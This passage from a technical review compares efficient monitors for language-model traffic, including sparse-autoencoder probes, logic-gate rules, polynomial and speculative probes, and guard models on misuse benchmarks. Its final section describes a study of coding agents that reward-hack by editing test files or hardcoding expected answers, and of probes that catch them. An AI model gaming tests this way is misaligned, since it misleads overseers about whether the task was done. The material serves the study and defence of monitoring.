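
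The loss looks small for ordinary classification. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on Gemma-2-2B activations for eight text datasets and tested them on examples without new combinations. Average accuracy was 95.8% with features from a search, 94.6% with features from a TopK SAE, and 95.6% with a linear probe on the raw activations.

The search took 200 rounds for each activation. With a 16,384-feature dictionary on Gemma-2-9B, that would take at least 12 billion multiplications per token for one layer, more than the whole model uses. Greedy search can also be slow. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it ran about 11,000 times slower than an ordinary SAE's encoder. For a label chosen in advance, a linear probe gets almost all of the accuracy with a tiny fraction of the computation. A search makes more sense after a conversation has been flagged, when an investigator wants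 a more reliable list of its features and can wait for the result.

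## Benchmark experiments on smaller feature extractors

An operator can reduce the compute an SAE needs in several ways, but the SAE is still worth running only if its features offer something that a probe on raw activations lacks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested for the most obvious advantage, higher accuracy, across 113 classification tasks and found no consistent gain.

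### SAE features against raw activations

The tasks were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a message is spam or a sentence is grammatical. The team ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B and trained classifiers on the last token's activation at layer 20, with up to 1,024 examples per task. Five types of classifier used the raw activation, including logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) and a small neural network. The SAE probe was a logistic regression on features that an SAE found in the same activation. It used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes.

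With 113 tasks, an SAE probe is likely to be the best method on some by luck. The team therefore simulated a practitioner who picks one method per task from validation results, without seeing test scores. They ran the simulation with and without SAE probes. When SAE probes were available, the practitioner chose one for 14 tasks, and the average test score was slightly lower than when they were unavailable.

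SAE probes brought no improvement on average in any of the conditions tested where a raw probe has trouble learning. The team tried as few as two training examples, class splits as uneven as 5% to 95%, and training sets with up to half the labels flipped. SAE probes also often did worse than raw probes when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", recognised English sentences that mention living rooms with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) On French translations it scored 0.64, because it did not activate on the French phrase for "living room" at all.

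Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE features on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak comparison can produce such an advantage. When the SAE probe and the raw probe both used only the last token, the SAE probe won on 2.2% of tasks. Its win rate rose to 19.6% when it could use each feature's highest value anywhere in the text while the raw probe still had only the last token. It fell to 8.7% when the raw probe could also use the whole text, through an attention probe.

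Newer SAEs have not done much better. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) presents a design that beats its rivals on a classification test in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, but improves only marginally on the 113 tasks. The 113 tasks are probably the better measure. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of the suite's tests and found that the version with these tasks was the most reliable, although even its scores did not clearly separate variants of the same design.

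Mislabelled text can't explain the gap between linear probes and SAEs either, because the gap remains in *SynthSAEBench* (2026), where every label is correct. The benchmark uses artificial activations built from known features. Linear probes detected these features with a mean F1 score of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. But the probes were trained on 2 million labelled activations, which no operator would have for a real kind of misuse.

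An SAE therefore needs some benefit other than accuracy to justify the compute it uses. It could help find behaviour that nobody has labelled, which takes a large dictionary and therefore a more efficient way to compute all of it. It could also show which concepts led to a verdict. That may take only a handful of features, in which case the operator can drop the rest.

### Encoders that compute part of the dictionary

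A Switch SAE divides the dictionary among smaller SAEs, called experts, and runs only one of them for each token. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, use a router that computes one weighted sum per expert and sends the activation to the expert with the highest score. With $m$ features split evenly among $N$ experts, the encoder takes

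$$C_{\text{switch}} = dN + \frac{dm}{N}$$

multiplications per token, where the first term is the router and the second is the chosen expert. Adding experts makes each one smaller but gives the router more to do. The total is lowest at $N = \sqrt{m}$, where the encoder does $\sqrt{m}/2$ times less arithmetic than a full one. For 16,384 features, that means 128 experts and a 64-fold saving.

Mudide and colleagues put the saving in encoder computation at up to 128-fold, but this leaves out the router. Their SAE for GPT-2 Small had 24,576 features split among 128 experts. Each token took 98,304 multiplications for the router and 147,456 for the expert. A full encoder takes 18.9 million, about 77 times the combined total.

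With the same number of features, the Switch SAE rebuilt activations less accurately than a TopK SAE, though mostly better than the older ReLU design. On Gemma-2-2B, a version with eight experts explained 95.5% of the variance in activations, compared with 96.1% for TopK. The team suspects that duplication causes part of this loss of accuracy, because some concepts appear alongside almost any topic and several experts have to learn them. Between 5% and 10% of the Switch SAE's features had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary, while the TopK SAE had essentially none. A monitor that watches only one copy would miss every token that the router sends to a different expert.

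Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, found that the problem was worse. In their tests on GPT-2, a Switch SAE with 24,576 features was no better than a TopK SAE with 768, which needs about the same computation per token. To address this, they run at least two experts for each token, keep the strongest features across all of them, and amplify the differences between features within each expert. They report 24% lower reconstruction error and 99% less redundancy than earlier designs with experts.

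Splitting the dictionary into experts reduces arithmetic but not memory use, since every expert has to stay on the GPU. It may not reduce memory traffic much either. If a server generates 64 replies at once and their tokens spread evenly over eight experts, nearly every step uses all eight, so the GPU still reads the whole encoder from memory.

In *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) make the encoder itself smaller. Their KronSAE computes two short lists of preliminary features and forms a final feature from each pair, taking one member from each list. The final feature has strength $\sqrt{uv}$ when the members' strengths, $u$ and $v$, are both positive and 0 otherwise, so it behaves like a logical AND. Two lists of four give 16 final features from eight weighted sums instead of the usual 16. In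 one example, a preliminary feature responded to the suffix "-like", compass directions and spiritual ideas. Pairing it with a feature for regional descriptions produced a feature for geographical directions alone.

On Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, KronSAE cut the encoder's arithmetic by more than 40% and lowered explained variance by less than 1%. The table applies both designs' formulas to one layer of Gemma-2-9B, on which neither team tested its design.

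| Encoder for 16,384 features | Multiplications per token | Memory for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Full encoder | 58.7 million | 112 MiB |
| KronSAE, lists of four | 29.4 million | 56 MiB |
| Switch SAE, 8 experts | 7.4 million | 112 MiB |
| Switch SAE, 128 experts | 0.9 million | 113 MiB |
| Linear probe, for comparison | 3,584 | 7 KiB |

Explained variance is weak evidence that the features are still good. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose components partly stayed at their random starting values, and one of these versions lost only 6% on this measure. Neither Mudide and colleagues nor Kurochkin and colleagues tested their features on the 113 tasks.

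Both designs also fit poorly with a monitor that needs only a few features. A Switch SAE must run its router before computing any feature, and KronSAE needs up to two weighted sums per feature instead of one. Computing only selected features depends on separate thresholds, as explained earlier, and KronSAE did worse with those than with TopK. With thresholds and 32 active features, KronSAE explained 79.0% of the variance, compared with 81.3% for an ordinary SAE with thresholds. These encoders are better suited to searching traffic with a full dictionary than to checking for a known list of harms.

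### Distilling a dictionary to 197 features

A smaller dictionary could serve many monitors at once if its features were the ones that matter most to the model. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such a core in an SAE with about 65,000 features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. ("Distillation" here means selecting features that stay useful through repeated training, not copying a larger check.)

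The experiments started from a Matryoshka SAE, which has nested dictionaries, each containing all the features of the smaller ones. Every dictionary has to rebuild the activation on its own. This encourages broad features in the smallest dictionary and specialised ones among the features that the larger dictionaries add.

The selection rule estimates how much each feature affects the model's prediction of the next token. Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the prediction loss at token $t$, which gives the direction in which a small change to the activation would raise the loss fastest. Let $a_{t,j}$ be the strength of feature $j$ and $\bar{w}_j$ its decoder direction, scaled to length 1. The feature's score is

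$$A_j = Q_{0.99}\left(\left|\,a_{t,j}\; g_t^\top \bar{w}_j\right|\right)$$

where $Q_{0.99}$ is the 99th percentile over a sample of tokens. A feature scores highly if it is strongly active and points in a direction to which the loss is sensitive. The rule then keeps the smallest set of features that accounts for 90% of the total score. If five candidates scored 50, 30, 12, 5 and 3, it would keep the first three, which account for 92%.

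A single selection could depend on chance in one training run, so Martin-Linares and Ling repeated the process. They copied the encoder directions of the selected features (the core) into a new SAE, froze them, reset everything else to random values and trained again. Then they scored the features in the core and the smallest nested group, and selected a new core. After seven cycles, the last two cores had 197 features in common.

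To check that these directions were useful, they trained one SAE with the 197 frozen directions and another with 197 random ones. The SAE with random directions learned to leave its core almost inactive, while the other kept using its core. But random directions are a weak baseline. Freezing 197 directions from an ordinary trained SAE would have been a harder test of the seven cycles.

The new SAEs did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench tests, but automatically written descriptions of their features became much less accurate when few features were active. According to Chanin's audit, some SAEBench tests are poor evidence. Scores on two of them, which measure the effect of deleting features, could fall as an SAE trained for longer.

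None of this yet reduces the compute needed for monitoring, because each new SAE still has about 65,000 features. Running only the core would cut the arithmetic by a factor of more than 300, but Martin-Linares and Ling did not train the core to reconstruct activations by itself or test it alone as a monitor.

The scoring rule is also poorly suited to misuse monitoring. A feature that is active on fewer than 1% of tokens has a 99th percentile of zero, so it can't enter the core, however dangerous its topic. Features for nerve agents or stolen passwords would probably be among the first excluded. A core chosen for its effect on ordinary text may help researchers compare SAEs, but an operator who wants to catch rare harms needs to select features by how they relate to those harms.

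### GateWatch: a logical rule for each task

GateWatch, Spanioli and David's system for running many small monitors, selects features separately for each task. It then combines them in a short rule made of AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates (XOR is true when exactly one input is). One of its rules sends a support ticket to human resources instead of IT if either of two features is active.

Such a rule needs yes-or-no inputs, so GateWatch records only whether each feature's strength exceeds the SAE's threshold. It then derives three inputs from each feature, which record whether it is active on the last token, on any token, and on at least two tokens. With 16,384 features in each of Gemma-2-9B's 42 layers, this gives about 2 million possible inputs.

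GateWatch ranks them by *firing asymmetry*, the difference between how often an input is true for positive and for negative examples:

$$r_j = \left|\Pr(b_j = 1 \mid y = 1) - \Pr(b_j = 1 \mid y = 0)\right|$$

An input that is true for 70% of spam messages and 10% of other messages scores 0.6. One that is true for 5% of spam messages and 60% of other messages scores 0.55, and the rule can use it with a NOT. The ranking scores each input alone, so it can miss useful combinations. Suppose a label is positive when exactly one of two features is active, and each is independently active half the time. Both features then score zero, although a single XOR gate would classify every example correctly.

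From the highest-ranked inputs, GateWatch builds candidate rules in three ways:

- **Compile** fits a logistic regression to the inputs and rounds its weights to whole numbers. Software for designing computer chips then turns the sum and threshold into an equivalent circuit of gates, which can have thousands of them.
- **Search** generates many short formulas, changes them at random and keeps the ones that fit the data best for their size.
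- **Train** sets up a small network in which every node starts as a weighted mixture of all 16 possible two-input gates. Training adjusts the weights, and each node then keeps the gate with the largest weight.

Compile prunes its circuit to reach the size limit, which is five gates in the main results. For each gate, it tries replacing the output with a constant 0, a constant 1 or either of the gate's two inputs, and measures accuracy on validation examples. The gate's importance is the accuracy lost under the best of these four replacements. Compile replaces the least important gates, uses the chip-design software to simplify the circuit, and repeats. One replacement can make many other gates redundant. In an example from Spanioli and David, fixing one gate's output at 1 reduces a circuit from seven gates to one.

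The experiments covered 24 of the 113 tasks, with about 1,000 training examples for most of them, and compared GateWatch with the earlier study's probes. Search had the highest average accuracy of the three methods, 80.49% with five gates or fewer, while Compile and Train both reached about 78.4%. The GateWatch figures in the table are for Search.

| Monitor | Layers and tokens used | Mean accuracy |
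|---|---|---|
| Best raw probe for each task | Layer 20, last token | 83.84% |
| Logistic regression on raw activations | Layer 20, last token | 83.76% |
| SAE probe, 16,384 features | Layer 20, last token | 81.66% |
| GateWatch, average 3.8 features | All layers, all tokens | 80.49% |
| GateWatch | All layers, last token | 78.54% |
| GateWatch | Layer 20, last token | 74.02% |

GateWatch used fewer than four features on average and came within 1.17 points of the full SAE probe's average score, matching or beating it on 10 of the 24 tasks. The average difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval (−3.6 to +1.3 points) includes zero. One of the ten results, on recognising AI-generated text, means little because 98.8% of the test examples belong to one class, so always predicting that class would match GateWatch's score of 98.84%.

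Much of GateWatch's accuracy depends on using more layers and tokens than the SAE probe. When it used the same layer and token, it was 7.64 points less accurate. Access to all layers recovered 4.5 of those points, and access to all tokens recovered another 2. Spanioli and David did not measure how accurate a raw probe would be with the same access. In Kantamneni and colleagues' test, the raw probe made up much of its shortfall once it could use the whole text, so the gap between GateWatch and a raw probe with equal access may well exceed the 3.35 points in the table.

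The results at layer 20 help explain the loss of accuracy. The logistic regression that Compile starts from uses up to 256 yes-or-no inputs and scores 79.17%, about 2.5 points below the SAE probe. Pruning its circuit from an average of 6,157 gates to five lowers accuracy by another 8.2 points. For the Search rules with full access, the logical form does not seem to reduce accuracy. Logistic regression, decision trees and other classifiers scored between 80.39% and 80.61% when they received the same few inputs. The loss comes from using so few features and perhaps from discarding their strengths, which these classifiers did not receive either.

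### How much memory the short rules save

Spanioli and David's main comparison is between a GateWatch rule and an SAE probe that keeps all 16,384 features in memory, which takes 4,380 times as much memory as the rule. A careful operator would keep only the 265 or so features that the classifier uses, and the probe would then take 71 times as much memory as the rule.

GateWatch uses more memory than a linear probe on one layer. In the serving test, 1,000 single-layer probes took up 6.8 MiB, or about 7 KiB each, compared with 26.3 KiB for a GateWatch rule, although the accuracy results list logistic regression at 112.6 KiB. Each SAE feature needs a weight vector as long as a linear probe, so a rule with 3.8 features takes nearly four times the probe's memory. GateWatch uses less only when the linear probe covers many layers (about 294 KiB for all 42) or when many rules share features. The server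 can run either 1,000 GateWatch rules or 1,000 single-layer linear probes with little loss of throughput.

### Topics are easier than relations

The average also obscures a consistent difference between two types of task. On 13 tasks where the label depends on which concepts appear in the text, such as spam or sentiment, GateWatch beat the full SAE probe by 2.57 points. On the other 11, where the label depends on how parts of the text relate to each other, it was 5.58 points behind. The largest deficits were 14.1 points on recognising wrong answers to questions (with only 99 test examples), 8.5 on judging whether an excuse is reasonable, and 8.3 on judging whether a statement about time is plausible.

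A few yes-or-no features can show that a text mentions a question's topic, but they can easily miss whether the text answers the question. Misuse monitoring often involves the same difficulty. For example, "How do I treat someone who has swallowed this poison?" and "How do I get someone to swallow this poison?" mention nearly the same things, so a short rule that detects the topic would flag both or neither. None of the 24 tasks involved live traffic or requests like these, so the size of the problem in practice is unknown.

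### What a readable rule is worth

On these tasks, a GateWatch rule makes about 33 more mistakes per 1,000 texts than the best raw probe. But the operator can inspect the whole rule, which could reveal that a monitor has learned a shortcut. By inspecting an SAE feature, Kantamneni and colleagues found a shortcut that accuracy on similar test data would not have exposed. In a dataset of human and AI writing, the AI texts more often ended with a full stop, and a feature for punctuation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82.

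But the feature descriptions come from language models and can be wrong. One feature identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, yet its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Spanioli and David's rule for grammatical sentences scores 80.00% with just three features, slightly better than the best raw probe, but two of the features' descriptions have no obvious connection with grammar. One mentions financial performance and scientific findings, and the other mentions legal terms. The descriptions may be wrong, or the rule may be detecting where the sentences came from. An operator can see from the rule that something needs checking, which a list of 3,584 weights would not have shown, but can't tell which explanation is right without investigating further.

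Monitors that use SAE features can still learn shortcuts, as *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found in a study of classifiers for malicious prompts. Errors in the SAE's one-pass encoder, the amortisation gap described earlier, can also activate a feature when its concept is absent. A correct rule then gives the wrong verdict for a reason that looks plausible.

Researchers can also examine a raw probe without an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues ran theirs over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that it scored highest on punctuation marks, which exposed the same shortcut in the AI-writing dataset. This method takes more effort than looking up a ready-made description, and it gives one overall pattern instead of several separate concepts. Spanioli and David did not test whether people understand their rules better than a short list of a linear probe's most important features.

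A readable rule is easiest to justify when someone has to defend each decision, such as an account suspension that a user appeals, and when the label depends mainly on topic. For blocking harmful requests automatically, the raw probe's accuracy probably matters more. An operator can also build the rule during development, use it to look for shortcuts in the training data, and then deploy a raw probe trained on the corrected data. The rule then adds no computation to serving a request, but it might miss a shortcut that only the raw probe has learned.

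## Benchmark experiments comparing probes with separate classifier models

A guard model does thousands of times as much arithmetic as a probe, so a probe can replace it if the probe makes few enough extra mistakes. Several studies have tested both on the same labelled data, and their results depend heavily on how much training each received and on who wrote the labels.

### High-stakes conversations

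McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise *high-stakes* conversations, in which a bad outcome could do serious harm. In one training example, a resident of a coastal town asks how to gather evidence against a chemical plant that is dumping waste. In the paired low-stakes example, a teacher asks how to revive pupils' interest in composting. Neither person wants help with anything harmful, so the label reflects what could go wrong, not the user's intent.

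GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training messages, many of them in matched pairs, in four languages and several tones. It also scored each message for stakes from 1 to 10, and the team discarded those that scored 4 to 7. In early versions, certain words revealed whether the stakes were high or low, so the team removed the messages where those words were most revealing. A classifier that only counted words still labeled 88.9% of the training data correctly.

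The tests used six outside datasets, including medical reports, social media posts about mental health and conversations in which a model uses software tools. These tests are *out-of-distribution*, meaning that their data differ in kind from the training data. GPT-4o labelled these datasets too, and the team again dropped unclear cases.

The two best ways of combining token scores were softmax pooling and attention pooling, with the plain mean close behind. Both compute a weighted average. If $s_t$ is the probe's score for token $t$, the pooled scores are

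$$S_{\text{softmax}} = \sum_t \frac{e^{s_t/\phi}}{\sum_u e^{s_u/\phi}}\, s_t, \qquad S_{\text{attention}} = \sum_t \frac{e^{r_t}}{\sum_u e^{r_u}}\, s_t$$

Softmax pooling gives high-scoring tokens more weight. A large value of the constant $\phi$ brings the result close to the plain mean, and a small one brings it close to the maximum. In the invented prompts from earlier, ordinary tokens score −1 and suspicious ones +4. With $\phi = 1$, the prompt with 20 suspicious tokens among 1,000 scores 2.8 and is flagged, while the harmless prompt with one stray word scores −0.35 and passes. With $\phi = 5$, the first prompt scores −0.74 and also passes. McKenzie and colleagues used 5, but the best value depends on the scale of the scores.

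Attention pooling learns the weights separately, through a second score $r_t$ for each token's relevance. This lets the probe give little weight to an alarming word in a harmless context, but it can also give too little weight to a word that matters. In one high-stakes message, "jammer" had a high harm score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the message as low-stakes.

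### An average of 0.916, and what it hides

McKenzie and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the same measure as the AUC used earlier. The curve plots the share of positive cases caught against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient.

The attention probe averaged 0.916 over the six test sets, compared with more than 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages. On the test sets, it did about as well as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B, the model whose activations the probe used, worked better. McKenzie and colleagues give two averages for it, 0.929 and 0.970. They give 0.877 and 0.916 for a prompted Llama-3.1-8B, so the probe either beat that model or tied with it.

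Two monitors with the same AUC can differ in the errors that matter most to an operator. Suppose monitor A scores 90% of harmful cases above every harmless one and the remaining 10% below every harmless one. Monitor B scores every harmful case above 90% of harmless ones but below the other 10%. Both have an AUC of 0.9, because a random harmful case outscores a random harmless one 90% of the time. At a false positive rate of 1%, A catches 90% of the harmful cases and B catches none.

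At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model 55%. In the earlier example of a million requests with 100 positives, the probe would catch 43 and the language model 55, each with 9,999 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to justify acting on users directly, and they suggest using the probe as the first stage of a cascade. Their claimed six-order-of-magnitude reduction in compute (about 500,000-fold on the corrected count) therefore applies to replacing a medium-sized model with a probe, which misses more cases when false alarms must be rare.

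The team trained the finished probe a little further on 32 examples from the kind of data it would face, half of them high-stakes. This narrowed the gap, clearly raising the probe's average AUC on the four datasets that had examples to spare. With more such examples, the probe overtook the prompted 70-billion-weight model. Training on the synthetic data first still helped when the probe had 256 of them. The team did not give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, so the experiment shows that a probe can adapt with few examples but not that it adapts better than a guard model would.

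### Polynomial probes that stop early

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation, so it can't represent some labels that depend on a combination of features, such as one that is positive when exactly one of two features is active. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are 1 for an active feature and 0 otherwise, no weighted sum with a threshold gets all four cases right. The square $(z_1 - z_2)^2$ does, since it equals 1 when exactly one feature is active and 0 otherwise.

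Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, add terms of this kind to a linear probe. They average the activations of all the prompt's tokens into one vector $z$ and compute

$$P_n(z) = w_0 + w^\top z + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \lambda_r^{[k]} \left(u_r^{[k]\top} z\right)^k$$

The polynomial's first two terms are an ordinary linear probe. For each higher degree $k$, the classifier computes $R$ weighted sums of the activation, raises each to the power $k$ and adds the results with learned weights $\lambda$. The main experiments used degrees up to 5 and $R = 64$. The team trained one degree at a time, fitting the linear probe, freezing it, then fitting the second-degree term to improve on it, and so on. An operator can therefore stop at any degree and still have a working classifier.

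The early-exit rule uses this property. The server computes the linear score and converts it to a probability $\sigma(P_1)$. If the probability is at most $\tau$ or at least $1 - \tau$, the server stops and uses that verdict. Otherwise it adds the next term and checks again, up to the fifth degree. For example, if $\tau = 0.2$, a prompt with a linear score of −3 has a probability of 0.05, and the server passes it. A prompt with a score of 0.5 has a probability of 0.62, so the server computes the second-degree term. If that adds 1.2, the probability rises to 0.85 and the server flags the prompt. If the linear score is wrong but extreme enough to trigger an early exit, the server never computes the later terms that might correct it.

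The team trained and tested on WildGuardMix, a set of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many disguised attacks. The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful prompts caught).

| Monitored model | Linear probe | Small neural network | Polynomial, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 88.03 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.53 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
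| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83.24 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe improved on the linear probe by between 0.04 and 1.35 points. With about 1,700 test prompts, each score has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 points either way, though comparisons between probes are somewhat more precise because every probe was tested on the same prompts. The gains were larger for some kinds of harm. On Gemma-3-27B, accuracy rose by almost 10 points for prompts about private individuals and for prompts about stereotypes.

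With early exit, the polynomial often scored about as well as when it computed every term, while using only slightly more weights per prompt than the linear probe. But early exit saves little computation on a single request. On Gemma-3-27B, the whole polynomial runs once per prompt and takes about 1.4 million multiplications, while averaging the activations of a 1,000-token prompt takes 5.4 million additions. Early exit would matter more if the server ran the polynomial on every token.

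Oldfield and colleagues also compared their probes with separate language models on the same test set. The polynomial probe scored 88.50 and the linear probe 86.86. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 86.63, and the guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B scored 76.85. However, the probes had been trained on about 69,000 prompts from the same collection as the test set, and the other models had not. The team acknowledges this and says it did little to optimise the general models' instructions.

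The probes' advantage may not hold on other datasets. Even within WildGuardMix, the linear probe on Gemma-3-27B fell from 97.83 on held-out training data to 88.03 on the test set. On ToxicChat, where about 7% of the real user prompts are toxic, only 44% of the polynomial probe's flags were correct, compared with 33% of the linear probe's. Oldfield and colleagues attribute this to a difference in how toxicity is defined. For example, "Show me some bikini wallpapers" is labelled acceptable in ToxicChat, but the probes had learned to flag such requests. An operator can give a prompted guard model a new definition in a sentence, but would need new labels to change a probe's. The team did not run the language models on ToxicChat, so it is unclear how much that flexibility would have helped.

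### Speculative Probing: a question put to the drafting layer

Averaging activations can hide a short harmful passage. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) instead appended a short instruction to classify the user's message and applied the probe to the activations after it, where the model can attend back to the whole message with that task in context. This raised AUC on unfamiliar data by up to about 4 points. Asking the model to sort messages into meaningless categories also helped, while an off-topic instruction did little. As with the 50-token question described earlier, the only added work for the full model is processing the extra tokens.

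*Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) feeds a learned question to a single small layer instead. Many recent models come with such a layer for speculative decoding, which speeds up generation. The layer predicts the next few tokens, and the full model checks these predictions in one pass and keeps those consistent with its own. Checking several tokens in parallel takes little longer than producing one, so good predictions save time.

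For each position, the drafting layer combines the model's last activation with the *embedding* of the following token (the vector that represents the token on entry to the model). It then looks back at earlier positions through its own KV cache. To classify a text, the server uses the layer as follows:

1. The model processes the text as usual, which leaves the drafting layer's keys and values for every token in GPU memory.
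2. At the end of the text, the server gives the layer a learned vector where the next token's embedding would go. This vector is called a *soft prompt* because it takes the place of a word but need not match any real one.
3. The layer looks back over all the cached tokens and produces one output vector.
4. A linear probe on that vector gives the verdict. In longer versions, the server first feeds the output back in with a second learned vector, and so on up to five.
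5. The server deletes the extra keys and values, so drafting continues as if nothing had happened.

Training changes only the soft prompt and the final probe. With a soft prompt of one learned vector, this amounts to about 8,200 parameters on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba. In a preliminary test, the task was to detect personal details hidden in half of the documents, which were up to 2,048 tokens long. A small neural network given only the average activation was 72% accurate. Speculative Probing and MultiMax, a design from Kramár and colleagues that bases its result on the highest-scoring tokens, both classified all 100 test documents correctly.

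The main experiments covered four tasks: spotting user instructions that contradict the system prompt, detecting pointless repetition in a model's written reasoning, judging whether that reasoning explores several approaches or follows one line, and recognising unsafe prompts in many languages. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with Qwen3.5-9B before the slash and Qwen3.5-27B after it. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, worked from written instructions alone.

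| Task | Network on last token | MultiMax | Speculative, one vector | Speculative, best of three lengths | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory instructions | 80.2 / 81.7 | 92.9 / 93.5 | 90.1 / 91.3 | 90.4 / 92.0 | 80.3 |
| Repetitive reasoning | 89.5 / 88.5 | 87.5 / 89.5 | 91.5 / 90.5 | 91.5 / 90.5 | 51.5 |
| Reasoning strategy | 76.5 / 74.5 | 87.0 / 81.5 | 84.5 / 85.0 | 84.5 / 85.0 | 53.0 |
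| Unsafe prompts | 74.1 / 75.0 | 80.5 / 77.8 | 76.2 / 76.2 | 78.2 / 78.2 | 78.1 |

Across four monitored models and four tasks, Speculative Probing matched or beat MultiMax in 8 of 16 cases. That count uses whichever of three soft-prompt lengths had the best test score, which an operator could not know in advance. With one learned vector in every case, it won 6 of 16.

The result on unsafe prompts is the most relevant to misuse and also the weakest. With one vector, Speculative Probing was less accurate than GPT-5.4-mini on every monitored model. With the best length, it was 0.1 points more accurate on the two larger Qwen models and less accurate on the other two. The best version beat two dedicated guard models, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (74.5%) and Llama-Guard-3-8B (67.3%), on all three Qwen models, but it reached only 65.8% on MiniCPM4.1-8B, below both.

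MiniCPM's drafting layer may be part of the problem. Its developers trained that layer after the main model was finished and on far less data, whereas Qwen's developers trained theirs together with the model. But the other probes also did badly on MiniCPM's activations, and Zhang and colleagues had only one model with a late-trained layer, so they can't tell whether the poor results come from how the layer was trained or from MiniCPM's activations more generally.

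Speculative Probing transferred better to new data than MultiMax did. Zhang and colleagues took the Qwen3.5-9B probes trained on unsafe prompts and tested them on WildGuardMix without retraining. MultiMax fell from 80.5% to 69.0%, while Speculative Probing with two learned vectors rose from 78.2% to 79.0%. This is one transfer between two datasets, but an operator may care more about it than about MultiMax's two-point lead on the original data.

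Speculative Probing needs less arithmetic than MultiMax only on texts longer than about 600 tokens. This is an estimate from the size of each probe, since Zhang and colleagues compare growth rates and did not time either one. A standard transformer layer of width $d$ has roughly $12d^2$ weights, and the drafting layer needs another $2d^2$ to combine its inputs. At Qwen3.5-9B's width of 4,096, one pass through the drafting layer takes about 235 million multiplications, while MultiMax takes about 410,000 per token. Most of the unsafe prompts had fewer than 50 tokens, and on those Speculative Probing does more than ten times as much arithmetic as MultiMax. MultiMax can also update its score with each new token, whereas Speculative Probing needs another pass through the layer for every check. Both probes need little computation compared with the model itself, which does about 9 billion multiplications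 per token.

### Catching coding agents that cheat

Some failures leave traces that a much simpler program can find. In *reward hacking*, a model earns a good score without doing the task. A coding agent might delete a failing test, or write a program that prints the expected answers without computing them. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems. The agent could edit the test file in some attempts and only read it in others. Its instructions were to pass the tests "by any means necessary". GPT-5.4 judged most attempts, and a fixed rule labelled the rest honest.

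The monitors were trained on 133,009 attempts and tested on new problems. The AUC here compares only attempts at the same problem, so a monitor can't raise its score by recognising problems where cheating is more likely. Delays were measured for one request at a time on a B200 GPU, except for the code features, which ran on a CPU.

| Monitor | Added delay | AUC, editable tests | AUC, read-only tests |
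|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with written instructions, untrained | 35.7 ms | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| CodeBERT, a small model trained on the task | 11.3 ms | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| Linear classifier on 22 features of the code | 1.2 ms | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Probe after asking the model whether it was truthful | 30.8 ms | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Probe on activations from writing the code | 3.2 ms | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Several such probes plus the code features | 8.4 ms | 0.996 | 0.999 |

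When the agent can edit the tests, the probe on existing activations clearly outperforms the prompted model, but a linear classifier that uses no language model outperforms both. In 98% of the cheating cases in this setting, the agent had changed the test file, which a program can detect directly. The activations contribute more when the tests are read-only. Combining activations with evidence that requires no language model caught 99% of cheating attempts at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 91% to 93% for probes used after prompting the model with a question about its honesty.

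The choice of label affected the results more than the choice of monitor did. Jiang and colleagues trained some monitors to recognise only cheating that worked, where the program passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. When the agent could edit the tests, these monitors had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 at recognising attempts to cheat, and most did worse than guessing. Monitors trained on the attempts themselves had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.998.

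The cheating rates in this dataset are weak evidence of how often cheating occurs in ordinary use. When the tests were read-only, the prompt stated that a program that recognises the example inputs would count as a success. Without that statement, the cheating rate fell to about 1%.

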